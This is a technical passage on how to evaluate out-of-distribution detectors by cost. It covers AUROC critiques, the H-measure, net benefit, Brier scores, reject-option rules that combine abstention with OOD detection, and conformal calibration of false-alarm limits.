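| A | k = 0.25, 20% | k = 19, 80% |
| B | k = 0.84, 35% | k = 64, 65% |

The tie comes from comparing A's cost at one pair of ratios with B's cost at another. Hand likens this to comparing two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights. The cost of a missed cancer doesn't depend on which software missed it, so the same ratio should apply to both detectors, and when it does, they tie only at k = 4.

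Hand also found a reversal on real data. Two simple models predicted which bank customers would be good or bad risks, one from personal details such as age and number of children, and the other from financial details such as mortgage balance. The financial model had the higher AUROC, 0.591 against 0.567, but when both models were scored with the same cost weights, the personal-details model did slightly better. Both models were poor and the margin was tiny, so the example shows that the order can change, but not that it often changes by much.

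### Replies in defence of AUROC

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, attributed the problem to Hand's assumption that users always set the best threshold for their costs. They considered this too optimistic, because users may know nothing about ROC curves, and the best threshold on validation data may not remain the best later.

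They propose a different story. Draw the weight on misses, w, uniformly between 0 and 1. Separately, pick a random input from an even mix of ID and OOD inputs and use its score as the threshold. The average of w · FNR + (1 − w) · FPR is then

(1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/4.

The recipe for w does not depend on the detector, so the charge of incoherence no longer applies. However, the recipe assumes an odd user who sets the threshold at random. Even a detector that separates the two classes perfectly then has an average loss of 1/4, because the random threshold is often poorly placed.

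Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, accept the mathematics but object that if the threshold does not depend on the cost, only the average cost matters. A user would then do better to find the best threshold for that average than to draw one at random. They add that giving every rank the same chance of becoming the threshold is a strong assumption that most people make without noticing. The assumption does not suit screening for Stoneman syndrome, for example, which affects about one person in two million, because nobody screening for it would want to flag 90% of the population.

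Both sides agree that AUROC measures how well a score separates the two classes. It can also be a sensible choice when capacity limits the number of flags. If reviewers can look at exactly K inputs a day and the detector always fills that quota, each additional catch replaces a false alarm and removes a miss. Flores and colleagues show that total cost then falls by a fixed amount with each catch, so the detector with the most catches has the lowest cost at every cost ratio. Precision among the top K is the natural score if K is known, and AUROC is a candidate if K could be almost anything. This defence of AUROC is weaker for a detector that decides on each input separately, as the skin system does, because it has no quota.

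### Repairs that keep the error rates

Of the repairs, cost curves discard the least information. Drummond and Holte plot the scaled expected cost from the previous section, w · FNR + (1 − w) · FPR, against w. Each threshold becomes a straight line that starts at its FPR on the left and ends at its FNR on the right, and the cost curve follows the lowest line at each w. Detector A's line is 0.05 + 0.15w and B's is 0.20 − 0.15w, so they cross at w = 0.5. Flagging nothing gives the line w, which lies below A's until w reaches about 6%. The plot needs only error rates from labelled test data, and readers can look up their own w. Its main weakness, which Flach and colleagues raised, is that it shows each detector at thresholds that a user may fail to find. Reducing the curve to the area beneath it also brings back a weighting that nobody chose, with every w equally likely, and A and B tie again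 on that measure.

Hand's own repair, the H-measure, fixes one set of weights u(c) for all detectors:

H = 1 − L/L_max, where L = ∫ R(c) · u(c) dc.

L_max is the same average for a detector that can't tell the classes apart, which does best by flagging either nothing or everything. H is therefore the fraction of L_max that the detector being scored removes. Computing H requires the prevalence, the ROC curve and a choice of u. Hand suggests choosing u from the beta distributions, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, and preferably one that reflects knowledge of the problem. The default is Beta(2,2), or u(c) = 6c(1 − c), which is symmetric about equal costs.

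At 20% prevalence, H with this default is 0.59 for A and 0.36 for B, so it ranks A higher even though their AUROCs are equal. A scores higher because the default emphasizes moderate costs. Only 2.3% of the weight falls on cost ratios above 10, and at k = 10 B has the lower cost per input (0.26 against 0.44, in units of one false alarm).

Users with very rare positives, in one case 0.032% of the data, complained that a symmetric default made little sense for them. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, responded with Beta(1 + π, 2 − π), which peaks at c = π, or k = (1 − π)/π. Their example is card fraud, where a false alarm may cost a phone call and a miss thousands of dollars. The change does less than it seems to. At 1% prevalence the peak is at k = 99, but the curve is so broad that half of the weight lies on cost ratios below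 about 2.4. (For balanced classes the formula gives Beta(1.5,1.5), and not the original Beta(2,2) as the paper states.) They also provide a version for experts with an estimate c̃ of the cost share:

Beta((m − 2) · c̃ + 1, (m − 2) · (1 − c̃) + 1),

where a larger m expresses more confidence in the estimate. The default has m = 3.

Critics consider the beta distribution no better justified than what it replaces. Flach and colleagues show that H is a rescaled area under a cost curve, with c instead of w and a beta distribution instead of a uniform one. They find that neither change makes H better justified than the plain area. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) also calls the assumptions arbitrary. Hand concedes that the default distribution is arbitrary, but argues that using the same arbitrary distribution for every detector is still better than using a different one for each.

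Partial AUROC keeps the ROC curve and discards the part that nobody would use. For false alarm rates up to a limit u, it is

(1/u) · ∫ TPR dFPR, taken from FPR = 0 to FPR = u.

A weighted AUROC replaces the sharp limit with a smooth weight on each FPR. The only extra input is the range of tolerable false alarm rates, which people often find easier to state than a cost. The average can still mislead inside that range. With an FPR limit of 20%, A scores 71% and B 47.5%, although at an FPR of 20% B catches 95% of OOD inputs and A only 83%. Hand's objection also applies, because the same weights on FPR correspond to different weights on costs for different detectors, and except in special cases nobody can hold both fixed. Flores and colleagues derived a variant bounded by cost ratios but advised against using it because the weights inside the bounds still depend on the detector's scores.

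### Repairs that need a cost ratio

Marwah and colleagues designed Cscore for security teams who are used to precision and recall:

Cscore = (1/P − 1) · R + k · (1 − R).

This score equals (FP + k · FN) divided by the number of OOD inputs. It is the expected cost in another unit, so lower is better. At k = 2, the skin detector scores 1.28, 1.00 and 1.40 at its high, middle and low thresholds. Flagging nothing scores k, and a detector does better than that only if its precision exceeds 1/(1 + k), which is 9% at k = 10. At 1% prevalence, detector A meets this requirement with a precision of 14%, but detector B does not, with 4.6%.

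Marwah and colleagues report that, across five cybersecurity datasets and several cost ratios, choosing thresholds by Cscore instead of F1 cut costs by 49% on average, and by up to 86%, when false alarms and misses had unequal costs. Some saving was certain because Cscore is the cost they measured, but its size indicates how much a team can lose by tuning to F1 out of habit.

Cscores calculated from benchmark figures can be misleading because Cscore depends on prevalence through precision, even though prevalence does not appear in the formula. A skin detector with an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 30% has a Cscore of 0.73 at k = 2 on a test set with 44% rare conditions. In a clinic where 1% of cases are rare conditions, the same detector has a Cscore of 10.5, five times worse than flagging nothing.

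Doctors have a similar measure called net benefit, from a method known as decision curve analysis. For a probability threshold τ,

net benefit = π · TPR − (1 − π) · FPR · τ/(1 − τ).

The threshold τ implies a cost ratio. A doctor who would treat at a 9% risk, but not below, implicitly values one catch at about ten false alarms, so τ/(1 − τ) is 1/k. At 1% prevalence and k = 10, A has a net benefit of 0.003, equivalent to catching three OOD inputs per 1,000 inputs with no false alarms. B has a net benefit of −0.010, which is worse than the zero from flagging nothing. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the lines for flagging nothing and flagging everything.

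Net benefit requires π and k, and is calculated for one k at a time. Flores and colleagues argue that averaging net benefit over several thresholds has no clear meaning. The formula holds the value of a correct detection constant and varies the weight of a false alarm, but patients who disagree about side effects also disagree about how much a successful treatment is worth.

### The Brier score as an average over cost ratios

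Flores and colleagues average cost over a plausible range of ratios, as the previous section described, starting from the regret R(c), which is the extra cost compared with perfect decisions. They assume that the user treats the detector's score s as the probability that the input is OOD and flags the input when s is at least c.

Consider one OOD input with score s. The user misses it at every c above s, and each such miss costs 1 − c. Adding these costs up over all c from s to 1 gives (1 − s)²/2. An ID input with score s raises a false alarm at every c up to s, at a cost of c each time, which adds up to s²/2. Both results are half of the squared difference between the score and the truth y, where y is 1 for OOD and 0 for ID. The mean squared difference is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. So

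Brier score = 2 × (average of R(c) with c uniform between 0 and 1).

The theorem in the paper omits the 2, but the proof in the appendix includes it. Log loss, the usual training objective for classifiers, averages the same regret with weight 1/[c(1 − c)]. This spreads the weight evenly over the logarithm of k, so extreme cost ratios get much more weight.

A uniform c is not neutral either. Half of its weight is on cases where a false alarm costs more than a miss, and only 1% is on cost ratios above 99. Flores and colleagues therefore limit c to an interval [a, b]. Write clip(z) for z moved to the nearest end of the interval if it lies outside. Then

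average R(c) over [a, b] = [mean of (y − clip(s))² − mean of (y − clip(y))²] / [2(b − a)].

The second term removes the error that even a perfect detector would have after clipping. The calculation takes two Brier scores and no integration.

Suppose a stream of ten inputs contains one OOD input, and experts estimate that c is between 5% and 20%. Detector A gives the OOD input a score of 0.04 and each of the nine ID inputs 0.02. Detector B gives the OOD input 0.25, eight of the ID inputs 0.04 each, and the remaining ID input 0.70.

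| Detector | Brier score | Average regret, c from 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.093 | 0.0875 |
| Jumpy | 0.107 | 0.0125 |

The cautious detector gets the better Brier score because the jumpy one is badly wrong about a single ID input. Within the plausible range, however, the cautious detector always misses the OOD input while the jumpy one always raises exactly one false alarm, and the cautious detector's regret is seven times as high.

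Flores and colleagues show the same effect in simulated medical tests for a disease with 20% prevalence. Four of their eight tests are enough to see it:

| Test | AUROC | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at τ = 5% | Bounded Brier, 5–20% (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Well calibrated | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Highly specific | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
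| Severely underestimates risk | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

The full Brier score ranks the highly specific test first and the highly sensitive one last, while the bounded version reverses their order and agrees with net benefit. AUROC is the same for the well-calibrated test and the one that severely underestimates risk because both rank patients in the same order, although the difference matters to a doctor who acts on the stated probabilities.

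Their real-data example is tamoxifen, which doctors give to women at raised risk of breast cancer. Guidelines recommend it above a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%, depending on the source, which corresponds to cost ratios between about 32 and 59. They compared two logistic regression models, with and without breast density as an input, and two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They modified one XGBoost version to use an internal decision threshold of 2%.

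| Model | AUROC | Log loss, full range | Log loss, 1.66–3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, without density | 0.601 | 0.156 | 0.0153 |
| Logistic, with density | 0.606 | 0.156 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.155 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost, 2% threshold | 0.591 | 0.193 | 0.0123 |

The modified model is clearly the worst on full-range log loss but the best, by about 20%, in the range where doctors disagree. It also has the best bounded Brier score. Its success in that range isn't surprising, because the team had tuned it to a point inside the range. The comparison also uses a single dataset, on which all four models rank patients poorly. Still, the standard scores would have led a hospital to reject the model that suited it best.

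Such scores are uncommon in published work. The team used a language model to check 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). Among papers with binary classifiers, 55.8% at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT reported accuracy. At CHIL, 78.8% reported AUROC and 27.7% AUPR. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score, log loss or a similar measure, and at ICML fewer than 5% did. A stronger model confirmed the pattern. People checked only a handful of papers, so the exact percentages are less certain than which measures are more common. The survey covers classifiers in general and has no separate figures for OOD detection.

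### Applying the repairs to OOD detectors

The Brier score and its bounded version take a probability that the input is OOD, and most OOD detectors don't produce one. Some output a distance or another raw number with no natural scale. The confidence-based baseline does output a probability, but of something else. A classifier that is 60% sure of "cat" hasn't put a 40% chance on the image being OOD, because it may simply be torn between cat and dog. (AUTC, the subject of a later section, also depends on the scale of the score.)

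Bayes' rule can in principle turn a raw score into the probability that an input is OOD. A developer can measure how common each score is among ID inputs, but the rule also requires the prevalence of OOD inputs and a sample of them that resembles those that will appear in use.

The ODIN results described earlier show how much that sample matters. At one threshold, with an FPR of 5%, the detector missed 11.4% of the scene photographs and 50.9% of the house numbers. If 10% of inputs are OOD, an input that the detector passes has a 1.3% chance of being OOD when the unfamiliar inputs are scenes, and a 5.6% chance when they are house numbers. At k = 50, the best policy is to flag inputs when this chance exceeds 2%. A developer who calibrated on scenes would therefore let the passed inputs through, but if house numbers arrived instead, flagging all of those inputs would have had a lower expected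 cost. Medical risk models are less exposed to this problem because the disease they predict is usually the same in next year's patients.

Cost curves, the H-measure, Cscore and net benefit work from error rates, so they need no probability scale. They still need labelled OOD inputs to measure the FNR. Cost curves and the H-measure also take the best threshold for each cost from the ROC curve of the test data, which amounts to calibrating the detector on OOD inputs that are supposed to be unseen. Their figures are therefore best cases for that OOD set. All of these scores use a single k, so they treat every miss as equally serious.

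A bounded range can still be used if it is applied to w, the cost curve's horizontal axis. Because w combines prevalence and cost, a developer can set a range for it without knowing either exactly. Suppose the prevalence is between 0.1% and 1%, and a miss is 10 to 100 times as costly as a false alarm. Then w lies between 1% and just over 50%. Detector A has a lower expected cost than B across almost all of that range, so the uncertainty hardly affects the choice between them. It does affect whether to use a detector at all, because flagging nothing has a lower expected cost than either detector when w is below about 6%.

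## Theory of costs when the detector guards another model

The expected-cost formula gives every false alarm the same cost. This is too simple when a detector decides whether to use a classifier's answer, because the answer may be wrong even on an ordinary input. For example, the classifier may mistake a common skin condition for another common one because the photograph is blurred or ambiguous. Sending that photograph to a clinician counts as a false alarm, but it prevents a mistake. The costs therefore have to include a third error, a wrong answer on an ID input that the detector passes.

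### Chow's rule for abstaining

The theory of abstention is older than OOD detection. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for a recognition system that may decline to answer. All inputs in this setting are in-distribution, so the system only has to decide whether its answer is good enough to use.

The conditional risk r(x) is the expected loss from the classifier's answer on an ID input x. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one costs nothing, r(x) is the chance that the answer is wrong, or one minus the probability of the most likely class. In the cost-based version of the problem that *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* attributes to Chow, abstaining has a fixed cost ε1. Answering costs r(x) on average, so the best rule is to answer when r(x) ≤ ε1 and abstain otherwise.

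*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class example with an abstention cost of 0.2. The system answers if either class has a probability above 80% and abstains if both lie between 20% and 80%. Probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision, so the system doesn't need to distinguish them. With two classes, the more probable class is wrong at most half the time, so abstaining is never worthwhile if it costs more than 0.5.

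### Adding OOD inputs

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, extended this model to a stream in which a share π of inputs is OOD. It has four outcomes:

| | Classifier answers | System abstains |
|---|---|---|
| ID input | Loss from the answer, r(x) on average | ε1 |
| OOD input | ε2 | ε3 |

The cost ε3 covers the resources a correct abstention still uses, such as a clinician's time. The model assumes ε2 is larger than ε3, so abstaining on an OOD input is better than answering.

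As in the two-error case, the best rule takes the cheaper action for each input separately. Weighted by how often x occurs among ID and OOD inputs, the two costs are

answering: π · p_ood(x) · ε2 + (1 − π) · p_id(x) · r(x)

abstaining: π · p_ood(x) · ε3 + (1 − π) · p_id(x) · ε1.

Write g(x) for the likelihood ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x). Requiring the first line to be no larger than the second, and dividing both by (1 − π) · p_id(x), gives the rule: answer when

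r(x) + (ε2 − ε3) · [π/(1 − π)] · g(x) ≤ ε1.

The first term is the risk that the classifier is wrong about an ordinary input. In the second, [π/(1 − π)] · g(x) is the odds that x is OOD, and ε2 − ε3 is the extra cost of answering if it is. The model answers only when the sum is below the cost of abstaining on an ordinary input. If there are no OOD inputs, the second term is zero and the rule reduces to Chow's rule. Franc and colleagues also prove that the best classifier is still the one with the lowest expected loss on ID inputs, so the classifier needn't change.

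As an example, suppose the system must decide whether to name the condition in one photograph. The skin study's penalties are 0.5 for abstaining on a common condition and 1 for answering on a rare one. We also assume a penalty of 1 for misnaming a common condition and none for a correct abstention. The classifier is 70% sure of its answer, so r(x) = 0.3. The image is equally typical of common and rare conditions, so g(x) = 1. If the prevalence of rare conditions is 20%, the odds are 0.25 and the sum is 0.3 + 1 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.55. The system should abstain because this is above 0.5.

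Calculating the costs directly gives the same result. The image has a 20% chance of being OOD, so answering costs 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44 on average and abstaining costs 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. If a correct abstention cost 0.2 instead of nothing, the sum would be 0.5 and the two actions would tie. In a clinic with 1% prevalence, the sum would be 0.31, so the system should answer.

### Costs now change the ranking

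Rearranging the rule shows how it relates to the two-error case. The system should abstain when the odds that x is OOD exceed

(ε1 − r(x)) / (ε2 − ε3).

In the two-error rule this limit was 1/k, the same for every input. Here k varies with the input, because a false alarm costs ε1 − r(x): abstaining on an ordinary input avoids the loss that the answer would have caused. With the penalties above, k is 2 for an answer that is certain to be right and 5 for the photograph with r(x) = 0.3. Once r(x) exceeds ε1, a false alarm reduces the loss, so the system should abstain however ordinary the input looks.

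The best order of inputs, from least to most suspicious, therefore depends on the costs. Consider two images at 20% prevalence:

| Image | r(x) | g(x) | Sum if ε2 − ε3 = 1 | Sum if ε2 − ε3 = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar but ambiguous | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Clear but unusual | 0.02 | 1.2 | 0.32 | 1.52 |

The ambiguous image is more suspicious than the unusual one if answering on an OOD input costs the same as any wrong answer, but less suspicious if it costs five times as much. The order switches at 1.4 times. Under the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the unusual image would always rank higher because only g(x) would count. Because costs affect the ranking here, two hospitals with the same patients and classifier but different costs can need different scores as well as different thresholds. A change in prevalence has the same effect, since π also multiplies g(x). Only ε1 still acts purely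 as a threshold.

Standard OOD benchmarks leave out r(x), so they reward a detector for passing every ID input, including those the classifier gets wrong. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, objected that most work on OOD detection aims to catch a classifier's failures but tests for an "outlier" label. They compared scores from several research fields on a wider range of shifts, including corrupted images and new subtypes of known classes. The classifier's plain confidence performed best overall, ahead of more elaborate methods.

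### Limits in place of costs

Costs are hard to compare when they come in different units. If a system estimates people's ages, for instance, its loss is in years, while a review costs money. Franc and colleagues therefore offer two models that keep the classifier's loss but replace ε1, ε2 and ε3 with limits. Both minimise the selective risk, which is the average loss on the ID inputs that the system answers. If the skin system answers 720 common cases and gets 36 wrong, its selective risk is 5%.

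Their definitions take ID as the positive class, so the terms need translating:

| Term in the 2023 paper | Meaning | Equivalent here |
|---|---|---|
| TPR, or recall | Share of ID inputs answered | 1 − FPR |
| FPR | Share of OOD inputs answered | FNR |
| Precision | Share of answered inputs that are ID | Precision of passes, not of flags |

In the terms used here, the first model minimizes selective risk subject to a maximum FPR and a maximum FNR, and it doesn't use π. The second keeps the limit on FPR but replaces the limit on FNR with a minimum share of answered inputs that are ID. That share depends on π. The invented skin detector at its middle threshold passes 720 common cases and 60 rare ones, so the share is 92%. At 1% prevalence, a system that answers everything reaches 99%, so a requirement of 90% would have no effect.

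In both models, the best detector again thresholds a weighted sum, r(x) + μ · g(x). The limits and the two distributions determine μ, so the user doesn't choose it. But μ takes the place of (ε2 − ε3) · π/(1 − π) in the cost rule, so any pair of limits still implies a cost for answering on OOD inputs. If the system's FNR is below the limit, μ can be zero, which assigns no cost to the remaining misses. Some pairs of limits are impossible to meet, which a developer can check beforehand on the ROC curve.

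### A high AUROC with more wrong answers

Franc and colleagues illustrated the conflict with artificial data in which they knew every distribution. The data had three overlapping ID classes and one cluster of OOD inputs, which made up 25% of the total. Four methods shared the best possible classifier and differed only in the score they used to decide when to abstain. Each was allowed to flag at most 30% of ID inputs and miss at most 20% of OOD inputs.

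| Method | Score | AUROC | Selective risk within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | g(x) only | 0.88 | 15.7% |
| B | r(x) + 0.2 · g(x) | 0.86 | 14.3% |
| C | r(x) only | 0.76 | Can't meet the limits |
| D | r(x) + μ · g(x), with μ free | 0.88 | 13.3% |

Method A separates ID from OOD inputs as well as any detector can, but has the highest error rate of the three methods that meet the limits. It raises false alarms on inputs that resemble OOD data and none on inputs that are hard for the classifier. Method D also has an AUROC of 0.88, but only because μ can be chosen separately for each measure, which lets D match A when the goal is AUROC.

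The second model requires at least 90% of answered inputs to be ID. At this prevalence, a system that answers 70% of ID inputs meets that requirement with an FNR of up to 23%, which is a slightly looser limit. D's selective risk under this model was slightly lower, at 12.9%.

Their tests on real images, from 2023, are weaker evidence. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and used three OOD datasets for each. The system had to answer at least 80% of ID images. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the results included:

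| Score | AUROC | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 0.871 | 0.68% |
| ViM | 0.872 | 1.23% |
| KNN | 0.896 | 0.67% |
| KNN combined with confidence | 0.896 | 0.65% |

KNN measures how far an image lies from its nearest training images, and ViM detects features that the training data don't explain. ViM matched the confidence score on AUROC but let through almost twice as many wrong answers. KNN combined with confidence had the lowest selective risk in all six comparisons, but ViM combined with confidence did no better than confidence alone.

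The FNR limit also had little effect in these tests. Franc and colleagues set it for each dataset at the highest FNR among the compared methods, so every method met it. Each method's selective risk was nearly identical across the OOD datasets, so the comparison mostly tested how well the scores detected misclassified ID images.

### Measuring both jobs together

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, instead set separate thresholds for an OOD score and a confidence score, and accept an input only if both scores clear their thresholds. Their rule accepts an input that barely clears both, whereas the weighted sum could reject it because the two risks add up.

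Their main measure, DS-F1, is the best F1 score over all pairs of thresholds, with a correct answer on an ID input as the positive result. It equals

2 · C / (2 · C + M + A + 2 · W),

where C is the number of correct answers on ID inputs, M the OOD inputs answered, A the ID inputs on which the system abstains and W the wrong answers on ID inputs. Li and colleagues count each wrong answer twice, once as a false acceptance and once as a failure to accept an ID input correctly. In the formula it therefore weighs twice as much as an answer on an OOD input, which would be the wrong way round for a clinic that fears missing rare diseases. On the OpenOOD benchmark, adding an OOD score to the confidence score helped clearly when the OOD images were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar.

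Paplhám and colleagues asked in July 2026 whether the same uncertainty scores do well on the different tasks researchers use to test them. One task is selective prediction, which is abstention in Chow's sense. Another is detecting regret, the part of a model's expected loss that a perfect model would avoid. Regret is more relevant if the fallback would face the same ambiguity as the model. If a photograph shows too little, a clinician can't do much better than the classifier, so handing it over reduces the expected loss by less than r(x) suggests.

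They ranked fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 images, showing how ambiguous each image is. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The rankings for regret and OOD detection correlated at only 0.18 with similar OOD images and 0.04 with very different ones. The rankings for regret and selective prediction correlated at 0.96, so a method's rank in OOD detection was also a poor guide to its rank in selective prediction. Chance variation between training runs doesn't explain the low correlations with OOD detection, because the rankings from two runs of the regret task correlated at 0.93.

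The disagreement was smaller on photographs of faces labelled with apparent age, where the correlations between regret and OOD detection were 0.64 and 0.47. Paplhám and colleagues used one network architecture for each dataset, so the exact figures may not hold for other architectures.

Scores can do worse than chance outside their own task. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) looked for inputs on which a detector's OOD verdict is unreliable. The score that did this best on CIFAR-100 was worse than random at finding the classifier's mistakes, both there and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

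### Estimating r and g

The weighted sum is the ideal score only if r(x) and g(x) are accurate. A developer can estimate r(x) from labelled ID data, usually as one minus the classifier's highest probability, but even that estimate can be poor. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule is not the best when the probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds for each class gave a better trade-off on remote-sensing images.

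The likelihood ratio g(x) is harder to estimate, and using confidence in its place can rank two images in the wrong order. Suppose the first image has a 90% chance of belonging to an unknown class, a 9% chance of being a cat and a 1% chance of being a dog. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs rescales the last two probabilities to add up to 100%, so it labels the image "cat" with 90% confidence. The second image is certainly a cat or a dog, with equal probability, so the classifier's confidence is only 50%. A confidence threshold between these values would accept the first image and flag the second, even though the first is the one that probably belongs to an unknown class.

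Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, prove that such failures can happen at every confidence threshold. They derive essentially the same weighted sum as Franc and colleagues from a formulation that limits the total share of inputs on which the system abstains. They propose two plug-in estimators, which put estimates of r and g into the ideal formula.

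The first estimator uses only ID data and takes an existing OOD score as a stand-in for g(x), so its success depends on that score. The table shows some of the ImageNet results. The measure, for which lower is better, averages the errors over all abstention rates and gives a missed OOD image three times the weight of a wrong answer.

| OOD images | Confidence alone | Plug-in with residual score | Plug-in with L1 score |
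|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 0.241 | 0.145 | 0.337 |
| Colorectal (tissue) | 0.218 | 0.149 | 0.283 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.252 | 0.270 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.378 | 0.333 |

The version with the residual score had the best result of any method on five of the eight OOD datasets. The version with the L1 score was worse than confidence alone on all eight, so the right formula doesn't make up for a poor estimate of g.

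The second estimator also uses unlabelled inputs recorded in use, which are a mixture of ID and OOD. Let m be the ID share of this mixture. Then

p_mix(x)/p_id(x) = m + (1 − m) · g(x).

A model trained to tell the recorded inputs from known ID ones estimates the ratio on the left-hand side. For an input that could only be ID, g(x) is zero and the ratio equals m, so averaging the ratio over such inputs gives an estimate of m. The equation can then be solved for g(x). If m is 0.5 and an image has a ratio of 2, then g(x) is (2 − 0.5)/0.5 = 3.

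In experiments, Narasimhan and colleagues used a random sample of ID images as the inputs that could only be ID. This works if OOD images look nothing like them. If ID and OOD images overlapped completely, the average ratio over ID inputs would be 1 whatever the mixture, and the method would estimate that there were no OOD inputs. The estimator had the lowest error on five of seven OOD datasets when the recorded mixture contained the same kind of OOD images as the test. When the OOD images were of different kinds, the estimators that used only ID data often did better.

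Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prove in *SCOD* that no method that learns from ID data alone can get arbitrarily close to the best rule for every possible OOD distribution. Such a method can still work if its assumptions about OOD inputs hold, but those assumptions can't be checked with ID data.

They also estimate g from an unlabelled mixture, accounting for the ID inputs in it. Using ImageNet with SSB-hard, a set of unfamiliar but similar-looking classes, they measured a weighted average of selective risk and FNR over all acceptance rates (lower is better). Confidence alone scored 17.5% and the estimated g alone 14.3%, but their weighted sum scored 6.4%. With standard OOD scores in place of the estimated g, the best weighted sum scored 17.4%, slightly worse than an older heuristic at 17.0%. The large gain came from a mixture that contained the same kind of OOD images as the test. A developer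 will have such a mixture only if future inputs resemble those already recorded.

### The missing prevalence

The cost rule also needs π, the prevalence of OOD inputs, which can't be estimated from benchmarks. More than half of the images in the OpenOOD datasets that Franc and colleagues used in 2023 were OOD, a share they called unrealistically high. A recorded mixture of inputs gives an estimate for the recording period, but the prevalence in use often changes.

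For this reason, the 2024 formulation leaves π out. It limits the FPR and minimises

(1 − α) · selective risk + α · FNR,

where α is a weight that the user chooses. The best score is then r(x) + [α · φ/(1 − α)] · g(x), where φ is the minimum share of ID inputs that the system must answer. A developer can set the threshold from ID data alone, and a change in prevalence doesn't alter the rule.

The prevalence returns as soon as someone converts α into a cost. Matching this score to the cost rule gives

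ε2 − ε3 = [α/(1 − α)] · φ · (1 − π)/π.

The main experiments in the 2024 paper used α = 0.5, which can weight the two kinds of error very unequally. If the system must answer 90% of ID inputs, this setting treats one answer on an OOD input as being as bad as 3.6 wrong answers on ID inputs when 20% of inputs are OOD, and as bad as 89 when 1% are.

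## Theory and practice of limiting each error rate separately

A developer who doesn't want to choose a weight such as α can report both the FPR and the FNR, or set a limit on one and minimise the other. The second approach is called the Neyman–Pearson paradigm, after the lemma described earlier. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) contrasts it with ordinary classification, which minimises a weighted sum of the two errors. A limit is useful for a clinic that knows its staff can review 5% of ordinary images but doesn't know how much weight to give a missed disease.

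### The cost ratio behind a limit

A limit still implies a cost ratio, because a slightly looser or tighter one would have exchanged some errors of one kind for errors of the other. The lowest-cost threshold is where the slope of the ROC curve equals (1 − π)/(π · k), so a developer can read the implied ratio from the slope at the chosen point:

implied k = (1 − π)/(π · slope).

The implied k is the number of extra false alarms per extra catch when the threshold moves slightly. Suppose a 10% limit on the FPR selects the middle threshold of the invented skin detector. The ROC segments on either side of that threshold have slopes of 3.75 and 1, so the limit implies a k between 1.07 and 4 at 20% prevalence. In a clinic with 1% prevalence, it implies a k between 26 and 99. A 5% limit on the FNR implies a k of 28 at 20% prevalence and 693 at 1%.

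The same calculation works on published results. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, set thresholds to meet three targets for the share of fire and smoke images missed. One of the two detectors gave these results:

| Target for misses | Images missed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 9.2% |

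Suppose one camera image in 10,000 shows fire or smoke. Tightening the target from 10% to 5% then adds about 2,000 false alarms for each extra fire image caught, and tightening it from 5% to 1% adds about 18,000. Anyone who prefers the 5% target to the other two would accept about 2,000 false alarms to catch one more fire image, but not 18,000. For the other detector, the two figures are about 1,200 and 14,000, so the same target can imply different cost ratios for different detectors. These figures are per image, and a camera takes many images of one fire, so missing an image is less serious than missing the fire.

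### Guaranteeing a limit on false alarms

Conformal calibration turns a limit on false alarms into a threshold, using only ID data. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the standard version:

1. Set aside n ID inputs that played no part in training the detector. These form the calibration set.
2. Compute the detector's score for each of them.
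3. For a new input, count the calibration inputs that score at least as high. Call this number r, and compute the p-value (r + 1)/(n + 1).
4. Flag the new input if its p-value is no higher than the limit α.

With 99 calibration images and a limit of 5%, the rule flags a new image if at most four calibration images score as high or higher, since (4 + 1)/100 = 5%. If the new image is also ID, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 5% chance of landing in the top five and causing a false alarm (or less if scores tie).

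The argument requires the new ID input and the calibration inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Measurements taken over time often violate this, because neighbouring readings resemble each other and conditions drift. The argument holds even if the detector is poor, so random scores would also keep the FPR at 5%, while missing 95% of OOD inputs.

The calibration set must also be large enough for the chosen limit. With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). For 18 inputs this is 5.3%, so a detector with a 5% limit would never flag anything. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 inputs.

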